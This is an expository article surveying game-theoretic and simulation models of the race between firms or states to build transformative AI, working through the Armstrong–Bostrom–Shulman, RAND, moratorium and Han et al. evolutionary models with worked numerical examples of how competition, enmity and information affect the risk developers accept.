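# Simulation models of the race to develop transformative AI: assumptions, findings and limits

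## What an AI race model contains and how it is run

An AI race model is a formal or computable description of two or more developers, either firms or states, competing to be the first to build a powerful AI system. That system is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society or the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have built such models since the early 2010s to study whether competition to be first makes developers take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

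The worry rests on the safety-speed trade-off, the assumption that precautions slow a developer down, cost it money or reduce its system's performance. If another six months of testing means that a rival finishes first, each developer has a reason to test less, even if it would prefer that everyone tested more. There have been no past races to transformative AI against which to check this. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, gave the lack of data as their reason for building a model. The results of such a model therefore depend on input values that the modellers chose.

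### Older races

Models of the AI race draw on older economic models of patent races, in which firms spend on research to raise their chance of finishing first, and the first to finish takes the patent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, traces the AI models back to this work, including Loury (1979) and Harris and Vickers (1987). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws on the same economics. It cites Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who argued that a monopolist will try to outspend its rivals to keep them out, and Doraszelski (2003), who found conditions under which a firm that has fallen behind invests to catch up. AI race models also draw on arms-race theory, which deals with states that arm because their rivals do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) cites Glaser (2000) from this literature.

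A firm that hurries in a patent race mostly wastes money. AI race models add the risk that the winner's system does enormous damage, possibly to the losers as well, and hurrying raises that risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first AI race model, the fewer precautions the winning team has taken, the more likely a disaster is.

### The parts of a model

Anyone who builds an AI race model has to settle seven things:

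- who the players are, and how many
- what each of them chooses
- how the choices turn into progress
- what the winner gets, and what the losers get
- what can go wrong, how likely it is, and whom it hits
- what each player knows when it chooses
- how a player arrives at its choice

The players are rarely named companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) has two firms, Gan's model has three laboratories, and the model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, has a leading economy and a following one. Models of imitation use much larger populations. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses 100, 1,000 and 1,024 players. They race in pairs, and the large population is there so that behaviour can spread by imitation.

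In the simplest models, players choose between safe development, which is slower and includes precautions, and unsafe development, which is faster and omits them. The unsafe rate is then the share of decisions that are unsafe, or the share of players who choose unsafe development. A second RAND model also uses a yes-or-no choice, with states deciding whether to accelerate. Other models let players choose a point on a scale. The scale may run from no precautions to complete safety, or from a full pause to maximum speed, or it may be the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes to research. Models can also rule out some choices. Gan holds safety effort fixed, so his laboratories can decide how fast to go but cannot decide to be more careful at a given speed.

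The rule that converts developers' choices into progress quantifies the trade-off between safety and speed. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer that always plays safe needs W rounds to finish, and one that never does needs W/s, where s is how many times faster it moves. With W at 100 and s at 1.5, values they use, the unsafe developer finishes after about 67 rounds. Under Gan's more elaborate rule, quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the pace, but research also becomes more productive as the systems improve, because AI helps with AI research. In both kinds of model, the lead is the distance in capability or progress between the front-runner and the next developer. If developers choose only once, before the race, the lead cannot grow or shrink in response to what they do during it.

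In Han and colleagues' model, the first player to finish takes the whole prize (10,000 units in their worked cases), and players who finish together split it. Each round also pays a small income from product sales, 4 units shared between the two players. In Gan's model, arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. The models set the value of losing using enmity, which is how much worse a developer finds a rival's safe victory than its own. Enmity runs from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as disaster). If a developer's own success is worth 1 and disaster 0, an enmity of 0.25 makes a rival's success worth 0.75.

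These models represent danger in two ways. A private setback risk is a chance of loss that falls only on the developer that took the risk. In the model of Han and colleagues, this risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer skips precautions. If skipping them in every round carries a 60 percent chance of losing everything, skipping them in half of the rounds carries a 30 percent chance. The rival keeps whatever it has earned, though an extension of the model covers the case where others suffer too. A shared hazard is a chance of catastrophe that destroys every developer's stake, whoever caused it. Gan expresses it as a monthly rate, and a rate of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

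In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) partly defend the assumption that the danger falls on the risk-taker alone. They argue that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first and most directly on developers and their immediate users. In models of climate change, by contrast, everyone bears the risk and nobody wants to pay, while nuclear powers are not much exposed to accidental harm from their own arsenals. Their argument seems right for a botched product launch but is much less convincing for a system that escapes human control, since nothing would confine the damage to the company that built it.

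A player may know only its own capability, everyone's, or no one's. It may have to choose at the same time as its rival, or it may see the rival's last move and respond to it. Han and colleagues include a strategy in which a player plays safe in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Players may also be unsure when the race will end.

### How the players decide

Economists usually assume that players calculate which choice gives them the highest payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is an essay on the race to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people in all kinds of mental work. It contains a payoff table small enough to check by eye. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

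| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. With these payoffs, the answer to the opening question is yes. Most of the work in AI race modelling is examining whether the payoffs really have this structure, and when they no longer do.

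In evolutionary game theory, players copy strategies that earn more, rather than calculating which strategy is best. For example, if unsafe developers have been earning more, some of the safe ones switch. Han and colleagues use a common formula in which player A copies player B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more B earns and β sets how strongly earnings matter. When B earns one unit more, A copies B with probability 73 percent if β is 1, and 52 percent if β is 0.1. If β is 0, the probability is 50 percent whatever the players earn.

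A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more on average than the alternative against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. In a large population whose players copy one another, the risk-dominant strategy spreads more easily. A Nash equilibrium need not be risk-dominant. Suppose the lone racer in the table earned 2.5 instead of 4. Holding back would then be the best reply to a rival that holds back, and racing would still be the best reply to a rival that races, so the game would have two equilibria. But against an opponent equally likely to do either, racing would earn 1.75 on average and holding back 1.5. Racing would therefore be risk-dominant, even though everyone would be better off if all held back.

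### Five ways of getting a result

Some modellers write equations for what each player gains from going slightly faster and what it loses in added danger, then look for the speeds at which no player wants to change its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does this for firms that can change speed at every date. In its model, a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* solves for how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A single solution can cover a whole range of parameter values, but the model has to stay simple enough to solve.

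Other models follow a population. An agent-based model is a simulation in which each actor has its own state and rule of behaviour, and the overall outcome results from what the actors do. Cimpeanu and colleagues come closest to this. They place agents on a network and randomly assign each a starting strategy, either always safe or always unsafe. Each agent races against its neighbours and adds up its earnings. The program then picks one agent, compares its earnings with those of one neighbour, and lets it copy that neighbour with the probability given above. For the most uneven networks, where a few agents have very many connections, they ran the simulation 25 times on each of ten networks, for 10,000 generations each time, and averaged the results.

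Few AI race models are agent-based in the full sense. Many papers that describe themselves as simulations evaluate a small game numerically, by putting values into a payoff formula and plotting the results. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), on a pledge by AI firms to share extraordinary profits, computes expected payoffs from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 imitators, who have no budgets, memory or plans, but they did not simulate this population over time for their main results. They assumed that players try new strategies so rarely that nearly everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. They then calculated the chance that a new strategy spreads from one player to the whole population (1 in 100 if it has no advantage), and used those chances to work out how much time the population spends in each state.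 This method is quicker than simulation and free of sampling noise.

A third approach is to compute a calibrated scenario. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that it reproduces chosen target numbers, which may be data or judgments. Gan's targets are judgments, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, going at full speed from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan scales the danger until the model gives 75 percent, and tunes the strength of the contest until competing laboratories choose to put half of their computing power into research. The speed at which they race is therefore an input, and the model cannot serve as evidence for it. Gan acknowledges this and lists which numbers he assumed and which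 he fitted. Modellers who do not want to commit to one set of inputs can repeat the calculation many times with randomly drawn ones. RAND applied this technique, known as Monte Carlo simulation, to its two economies.

A race model can also use human players instead of a theory of how players decide. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The experimenters varied the maximum private risk between groups (10, 60 or 90 percent) and kept the competition the same. Tabletop games are less structured. Players play the roles of companies or governments, and much of what happens is not in any payoff table. In both formats people make the decisions, but they are not running an AI company and have far less to lose.

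Most recently, researchers have used large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, as the players. The model receives the rules and the state of the race as text and answers with a move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-player race of the same safe-or-unsafe type, plus a version for larger groups, and hides every answer until all the players have responded. A weakness of this method is that rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even when the task stays the same. A model may also fail to track the score, and then its moves are not really decisions about the race. The researchers therefore check that each model can follow the game before interpreting its moves.

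## The one-shot race: number of teams, hostility and knowledge of rivals

The model of Armstrong and colleagues is one of the simplest, because each developer makes only one decision, and makes it before the race begins. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, published the model as a report, and a journal version followed in 2016.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level alone, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

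The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap if μ is 5. As μ approaches 0, the teams become practically equal in capability, and in equilibrium none of them takes any precautions.

### The runner-up limits the leader's safety

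Suppose that every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and s the leader's safety level. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s, the value of a rival's safe win times the chance that the win is safe. To win instead, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, and it then expects about s − Δ. Undercutting pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to es > Δ.

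The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, the highest it can go without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. If its lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e, the level is 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. Either halving the lead to 0.15 or doubling enmity to 1 raises the risk to 70 percent. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more removes the risk. These figures, like the other worked numbers below, are calculations from the formula. The most capable team wins in all of these cases, and competition affects only its level of safety.

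When enmity is below 1, less safe equilibria also exist. In the example, the leader could be stuck at a safety of 0.4 because the runner-up has chosen 0.1, and the leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious. But the runner-up would regret winning, since it values a win at 0.1 less than a safe victory by the leader. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the safest equilibrium, which is the one that remains if the runner-up avoids such choices. Their 40 percent is therefore the lowest risk at any equilibrium in this example.

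### More teams and more enmity

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. The expected lead is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. If μ is no larger than e, the average risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. If μ is larger than e, some leads are big enough for complete safety, and the formula gains a term, (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n). With μ at 2 and e at 1, the risk is 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five.

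Only the ratio of μ to e matters in these formulas, so halving enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling the importance of capability. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, while people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that a pledge to give away part of any extraordinary profits also works by lowering enmity.

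Racing also lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, each team expects a payoff of 1/6 before it learns the capabilities, compared with 1/2 if both took full precautions.

A short computer program reproduces the averages. It draws n random numbers between 0 and μ, subtracts the second largest from the largest, and divides the difference by e. It then caps the result at 1 and subtracts it from 1 to get the disaster risk in one simulated race. Averaging 100,000 such races with two teams should give a figure within about 0.15 percentage points of 66.7 percent in most runs.

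The program also makes it easy to change the assumption that all capabilities between 0 and μ are equally likely. This assumption caps capability, so as more teams enter, the best ones cluster near the cap and the lead shrinks. If capabilities instead follow an exponential distribution, with many weak teams, a few strong ones and no cap, the expected gap between the best two is the same for any number of teams. With an average capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 57 percent whether there are two teams or fifty. If the strongest teams tend to be even further ahead, as in a Pareto distribution (commonly used to describe large fortunes), extra teams lower the risk. So when capabilities are public, the finding that more teams mean more danger depends on the shape of the distribution, although the effect of a close runner-up does not.

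This matters for the advice to merge teams, which Armstrong and colleagues call the most helpful way to reduce their number. They compare five teams with two by drawing new capabilities for every team, whereas a real merger changes particular gaps. For example, three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5 face a risk of 40 percent. If the top two merge without losing capability, their lead over the remaining team is at least 0.4 and the risk is at most 20 percent. If the two weaker teams instead merge and reach a combined capability of 0.8, the top team's lead falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80 percent, although there is one team fewer.

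### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In one version, no team knows any capability, not even its own. A laboratory can know its staff and budget, for example, without knowing how hard the problem is or which route will solve it. All teams are then in the same position, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth es to it, so its expected gain is about ε × es/μ. It also adds ε to the danger of its own system, which matters only if it wins, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

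In the other version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

Armstrong and colleagues plotted the resulting risks as curves. The values below come from putting numbers into their formulas.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | Risk, no knowledge | Risk, own capability known | Risk, all capabilities known |
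|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close weighs the average benefit of cutting corners, which is often too small to justify the danger. When all capabilities are public, two teams that are nearly level know it and have a strong reason to cut corners. The paper presents this result as an example of an "information hazard", a term that Nick Bostrom, one of the model's three authors, had earlier coined for true information that does harm by spreading.

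Knowing more about rivals can reduce the risk, although the paper's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about each other and about themselves. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a risk of 56 percent, which falls to 42 percent when they also know each other's. The paper's discussion acknowledges such cases and suggests sharing information in them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also finds that disclosure can raise or lower the risk.

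The last two rows show when extra teams matter less, or even help. If teams know only their own capability, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely with each added team. In that case, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1 percent. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises it from 10 to 22 percent.

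A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that a laboratory does not set its safety effort only once, since its leaders might spend far more on safety when they come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. The objection weakens the claim that knowing one's own capability is dangerous, because that knowledge could also alert a team to the danger. It weakens the claim about rivals less, because a team that discovers a close competitor late in the race still has a reason to hurry.

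### When holding back is in a state's interest

Many political arguments about the AI race concern the simpler choice of whether to race or hold back. With two players and two choices, each player has four possible payoffs, and how it ranks them determines what kind of game it is in.

| Ranking of payoffs | Type of game | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone beats both holding back, which beats both racing, which beats holding back alone | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
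| Both holding back beats racing alone, and both racing beats holding back alone | Coordination game | Both hold back, or both race |
| Both holding back beats racing alone, and holding back alone beats both racing | Restraint is always the best reply | Both hold back |

The payoff table from *Against racing to AGI* in the previous section was a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. *Against racing to AGI* then argues that 4 is too high, because rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres before its lead became permanent. It lowers the payoff to 3 and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. It does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one (1 rather than 0), so a player with any doubt about its rival would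 race. Restraint is the better response to a restrained rival only if the payoff from racing alone is below 3.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the ranking from the size of the prize and the danger. In their RAND model, two states decide at the same time whether to accelerate. The state that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from loss of control, new weapons in the wrong hands or war between great powers.

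Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25 percent. One state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Choices | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a state's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a coordination game if c is above 2. In the coordination game, mutual restraint is stable once both states expect it, but it may still be hard to reach. When c is 3, accelerating is risk-dominant, because against a rival equally likely to accelerate or hold back it earns 4 on average, while restraint earns 3.5. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when c exceeds 4, twice the gain in expected prize from accelerating.

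Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because the model assumes that one accelerating state brings on the whole cost. If c were 1,000, both states would get −994 by accelerating, and a state that stopped alone would get −996. Once the rival races, joining in makes a state more likely to win and adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and note that two racing states might be more dangerous than one. If the second racer added a further 3 to the cost in the example where c is 3, both would get 0 by racing, and a state holding back alone would still get 1. Mutual restraint would then be the only equilibrium. So whether a country should race because its rival is racing depends heavily on how much danger the second racer adds.

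Abraham and colleagues also let the two states collect income from ordinary AI in every round until AGI arrives. If each state sticks to one policy throughout, this income can outweigh the temptation to accelerate, provided that holding back together earns more per round than accelerating alone. With c at 1, the temptation is 1. An extra 0.11 per round offsets it if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, but it takes an extra 1 per round if the chance is 50 percent. Caution may not earn more, since faster developers usually have better products to sell. The condition is weaker for states that can see and punish each other's moves. If AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, their mutual restraint can last as long as it earns more than mutual acceleration. But Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment works only if a state can detect that its rival has accelerated.

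### A moratorium between two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. They use Armstrong and colleagues' rule that the winner's safety determines the danger, but allow only two safety levels, 1 for a pause and 0.85 for racing. The resulting 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racer wins is their judgment, based on surveys of AI researchers.

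A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and each side loses C in a catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures how much luck affects the contest. When σ is 0.1 and the states are equally capable, a state that races beats one that pauses 82 percent of the time.

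With two equal states, W at 1 (so that losing is worth nothing) and C at 3, a state gets 0.50 if both pause, 0.33 if it races alone, −0.03 if both race and −0.19 if it pauses alone. This is a coordination game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. They call the game Preemption if mutual racing is the only stable outcome, and Safe Harmony if both states find it rational to pause. Their formulas give the severity of catastrophe at which equal states move from one world to the next.

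| Winner's advantage (W) | Luck (σ) | Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C exceeds | Pausing is the best reply even to racing if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A larger role for luck favours a pause, because cutting corners then gives a team less certainty of winning. The first threshold also depends on the assumption that racing carries a 15 percent risk. If the risk were 5 percent and the boost from racing correspondingly smaller, C would have to exceed 2.9 instead of 1.6 in the top row.

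Unequal states can end up in a fourth world, Subversion, where the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. With a lead of 0.2, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The weaker state accepts the danger because racing alone raises its chance of winning to 38 percent, from 12 percent if both pause. A larger lead therefore doesn't always make restraint easier. It does in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, because a runner-up far enough behind can win only by taking risks it doesn't want to take.

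Allowing C to exceed 1, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, is mostly a difference of scale. Rescaling the payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win 1 gives Roussel and colleagues' game an enmity of W/(1 + C), which is 0.25 when W is 1 and C is 3. The 2013 model therefore already included catastrophes far worse than defeat, as low enmity. The worlds of Trust and Subversion result from the restriction to two safety levels combined with luck in who wins.

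The formulas also model a "moratorium" as something more like slower development with full precautions. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. In a real moratorium, nobody would win while it lasted, and the extra time might not solve the safety problem. Similarly, Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so the formulas exclude a race that nobody wins.

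Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite opinion polls, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure how the American or Chinese government would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. Among equal states, a C of 2 would make a mutual pause stable in all three rows of the table, but in no row would it be enough to make a state pause while its rival raced.

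## The repeated race: how unsafe development spreads by imitation

In the one-shot models, each developer decides once, after working out which choice is best. In the model of Han and colleagues, two developers choose again in every round and behaviour spreads by imitation, so a developer may cut corners simply because another did so and prospered. In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, Han and colleagues add that belief in a race can create one where none existed.

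### What a round pays

Both developers sell AI products while they race. The market is worth b per round, and they divide it in proportion to their speed, which is 1 for a safe developer and s for an unsafe one. Precautions cost a safe developer c per round. An unsafe developer avoids that cost, but in each round, with probability p_fo, customers find out and buy nothing from it. A safe rival then gets the whole market.

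In the main example of a short race, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and p_fo is 0.5, which gives the following average incomes.

| Developer | Rival | Income per round | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 | 1.5 |

These differences are small next to the prize B, which is 10,000 in a race of W = 100 rounds. Two safe developers finish together and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets all 10,000 after about 67 rounds, or 150 per round. Two unsafe developers each get 75 per round. Because the model counts payoffs per round, finishing sooner raises a developer's payoff even when the prize is split.

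An unsafe developer then loses everything with probability p_r, the private setback risk. Adding the prize to the market income gives the payoff matrix for developers that never change their behaviour.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 | 1.8 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + 1.2) = 151.2(1 − p_r) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + 1.5) = 76.5(1 − p_r) |

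### Three zones of risk

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 51 is more than 76.5(1 − p_r), which means that p_r must exceed 1/3. For a short race in general, the market income is small enough to ignore. The condition becomes

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe development spreads is a separate matter, which depends on whether it is risk-dominant, with both kinds of rival counted equally. A safe developer gets half a prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize from a safe rival and half a prize from an unsafe one, so it collects three halves to the safe developer's one, and collects them s times as fast. Safe development is therefore risk-dominant if

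1 > 3s(1 − p_r), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent, and including the market income lowers the upper one to 77 percent. Han and colleagues call the range below 33 percent the innovation zone, where unsafe development spreads and also earns developers more. The range above 78 percent is the compliance zone, where safe development spreads and earns more. In the dilemma zone between them, developers would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe development takes over.

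At a risk of 60 percent, which falls in the dilemma zone, developers again face a prisoner's dilemma. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns 60.5 and a safe one earns 51. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer earns 30.6 and a safe one earns 1.8. Being unsafe earns more in both cases, so everyone ends up unsafe and earns 30.6 instead of the 51 they would earn if everyone were safe.

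Once the risk passes 66 percent, a lone unsafe developer earns less than 51, so mutual safety becomes stable and the developers are in a coordination game. Unsafe play is risk-dominant until the risk reaches 77 percent, and safe play is risk-dominant above that. Mutual unsafe play also remains stable until the risk reaches about 98 percent, because a developer that switched to safety alone would be certain to lose the race. So even in most of the compliance zone, whether a developer does better by being safe depends on what the others do.

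The dilemma zone is widest when cutting corners speeds development only slightly. With s at 1.1, it covers a 9 to 70 percent chance of losing everything, and with s at 3, only 67 to 89 percent. An unsafe developer that is 10 percent faster takes the whole prize from a safe rival, but two unsafe developers gain little from finishing 10 percent sooner. With s at 3, they gain so much from finishing early that, in the model, a 60 percent chance of losing everything is worth taking.

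Detection barely affects the short race. If customers never found out about unsafe development, safe development would be risk-dominant above 77.5 percent; if they always found out, the threshold would be 76 percent. An unsafe developer that is caught loses one round of sales but can still win the prize. Later models add penalties that work differently, by slowing the offender down.

### How one unsafe developer converts the rest

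In the population of 100 with 99 safe developers, one unsafe developer and a setback risk of 60 percent, the unsafe developer's average payoff is 60.5 per round and the others' is 50.5. Han and colleagues set β, the strength of imitation, to 0.1. A safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one then becomes unsafe with probability 73 percent, while the unsafe one would become safe with probability 27 percent. Each switch to unsafe development leaves the remaining safe developers with more unsafe rivals, and they fall further behind.

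Under the paper's formula, these payoffs give the lone unsafe developer a 64 percent chance of eventually converting all 99 others, compared with 1 percent if it had no payoff advantage. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones earns 1.8 while the others earn 30.9 each, and it has practically no chance of converting them.

At a risk of 90 percent, imitation favours safety in the long run, but an unsafe population can take a very long time to change. The first safe developer still earns less than its unsafe rivals (1.8 against 7.7), and safe developers earn more only when there are more than about 15 of them. The chance that a single safe newcomer leads the population past that point is about 1 in 1,000, a tenth of what it would be if earnings played no role. Once the population is safe, it almost never reverts. The share of time a population spends in each state, which Han and colleagues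 report, is therefore a poor guide to how soon a population that starts out unsafe would become safe.

Developers in the model also have better information than real companies would. They compare average payoffs that already include the chance of a setback. A real company looking at a successful rival that cut corners would see winnings of 151, but not the six in ten such rivals that lost everything. If companies copy the survivors they can see, unsafe development will spread at higher levels of risk than the formulas imply. A more basic problem is that there are no winners to copy yet, because nobody has finished a race to transformative AI. Companies could copy the winners of smaller races along the way, such as product launches, but the prizes are smaller.

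### Why answering in kind fails in a short race

The population also contains conditionally safe developers, which start safe and then copy their rival's last move. They don't help in the short race, although similar strategies protect cooperation in many repeated games because nobody can exploit them for long. An unsafe developer finishes in 66.7 rounds. A conditionally safe rival spends one round being safe and 66 more being unsafe, so it finishes after 67. It loses the whole prize by a third of a round and earns 1.5 per round, slightly less than a developer that stays safe throughout.

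That result depends on giving the whole prize to whichever developer finishes first, even by a single round. If developers who finish within one round of each other instead split the prize, and the conditional developer bears the setback risk like any other that skips precautions, it earns the same as an unsafe rival when they meet and 51 when it meets another conditional developer. Conditional play would then be risk-dominant over unsafe play at any risk above 33 percent, which is also the level above which safety leaves everyone better off. Unsafe developers could still exploit those that are unconditionally safe. But the conclusion that reciprocity cannot work in a short race holds only if a rival cannot make up a tiny lead and that lead wins the whole prize.

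### What happens to the prize after a setback

When an unsafe developer suffers a setback in this model, it loses the prize, but the safe rival still working through the remaining rounds doesn't get it. This makes sense if the setback comes after the winner has permanently captured the market, but less so if the unsafe developer's system fails during the race, since the rival would then carry on and win.

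Letting the survivor win changes the result more than any other adjustment considered here. If setbacks strike unsafe developers independently and whoever is left takes the prize, a safe developer facing an unsafe one has a good chance of winning. Two unsafe developers also do better, because each may take the other's share if the other fails. With s at 1.5 and the market income ignored, mutual safety has a higher payoff than mutual unsafe development above a risk of 58 percent, and safe development is risk-dominant above 59 percent. The dilemma zone shrinks from 44 percentage points to less than 2.

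Han and colleagues extend the model to cover wider harm by making a safe developer lose some or all of its payoff if its unsafe rival suffers a disaster. The boundaries for the short race do not change, which the paper presents as evidence that the results hold for collective risks. But the safe developer has already lost the race by then and has a payoff of only 1.8 to lose. Two unsafe developers face no more danger than before, since the extension does not change their payoffs.

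Suppose the hazard is truly shared, so that a disaster caused by either developer harms both. If two unsafe developers each independently cause a disaster with probability p_r, both survive with probability (1 − p_r)². The dilemma zone still exists, but it now runs from 18 to 71 percent. Unsafe development is good for developers as a group only below 18 percent, a much smaller range than before, because a second careless developer adds to the danger. It stops spreading above 71 percent, a somewhat lower threshold than before.

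### More than two developers

The supplement to the paper extends the race to groups of N developers. Developers who tie for first split the prize, so a safe developer gets a share, B/(NW) per round, only if everyone else in the group is safe too. An unsafe developer gets sB/W divided by the number of unsafe developers in the group.

To find out which strategy is risk-dominant in a group, the calculation gives equal weight to every possible number of unsafe rivals, from none to all. The unsafe developer's winnings then add up to (1 − p_r)(sB/W)H_N, where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. Safe development is risk-dominant if B/(NW) is larger than this, or

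p_r > 1 − 1/(sNH_N).

For two developers, H_N is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 − 1/(3s), as before. The point at which mutual safety becomes worthwhile does not depend on N.

| Developers | Mutual safety pays more above | Safe development is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

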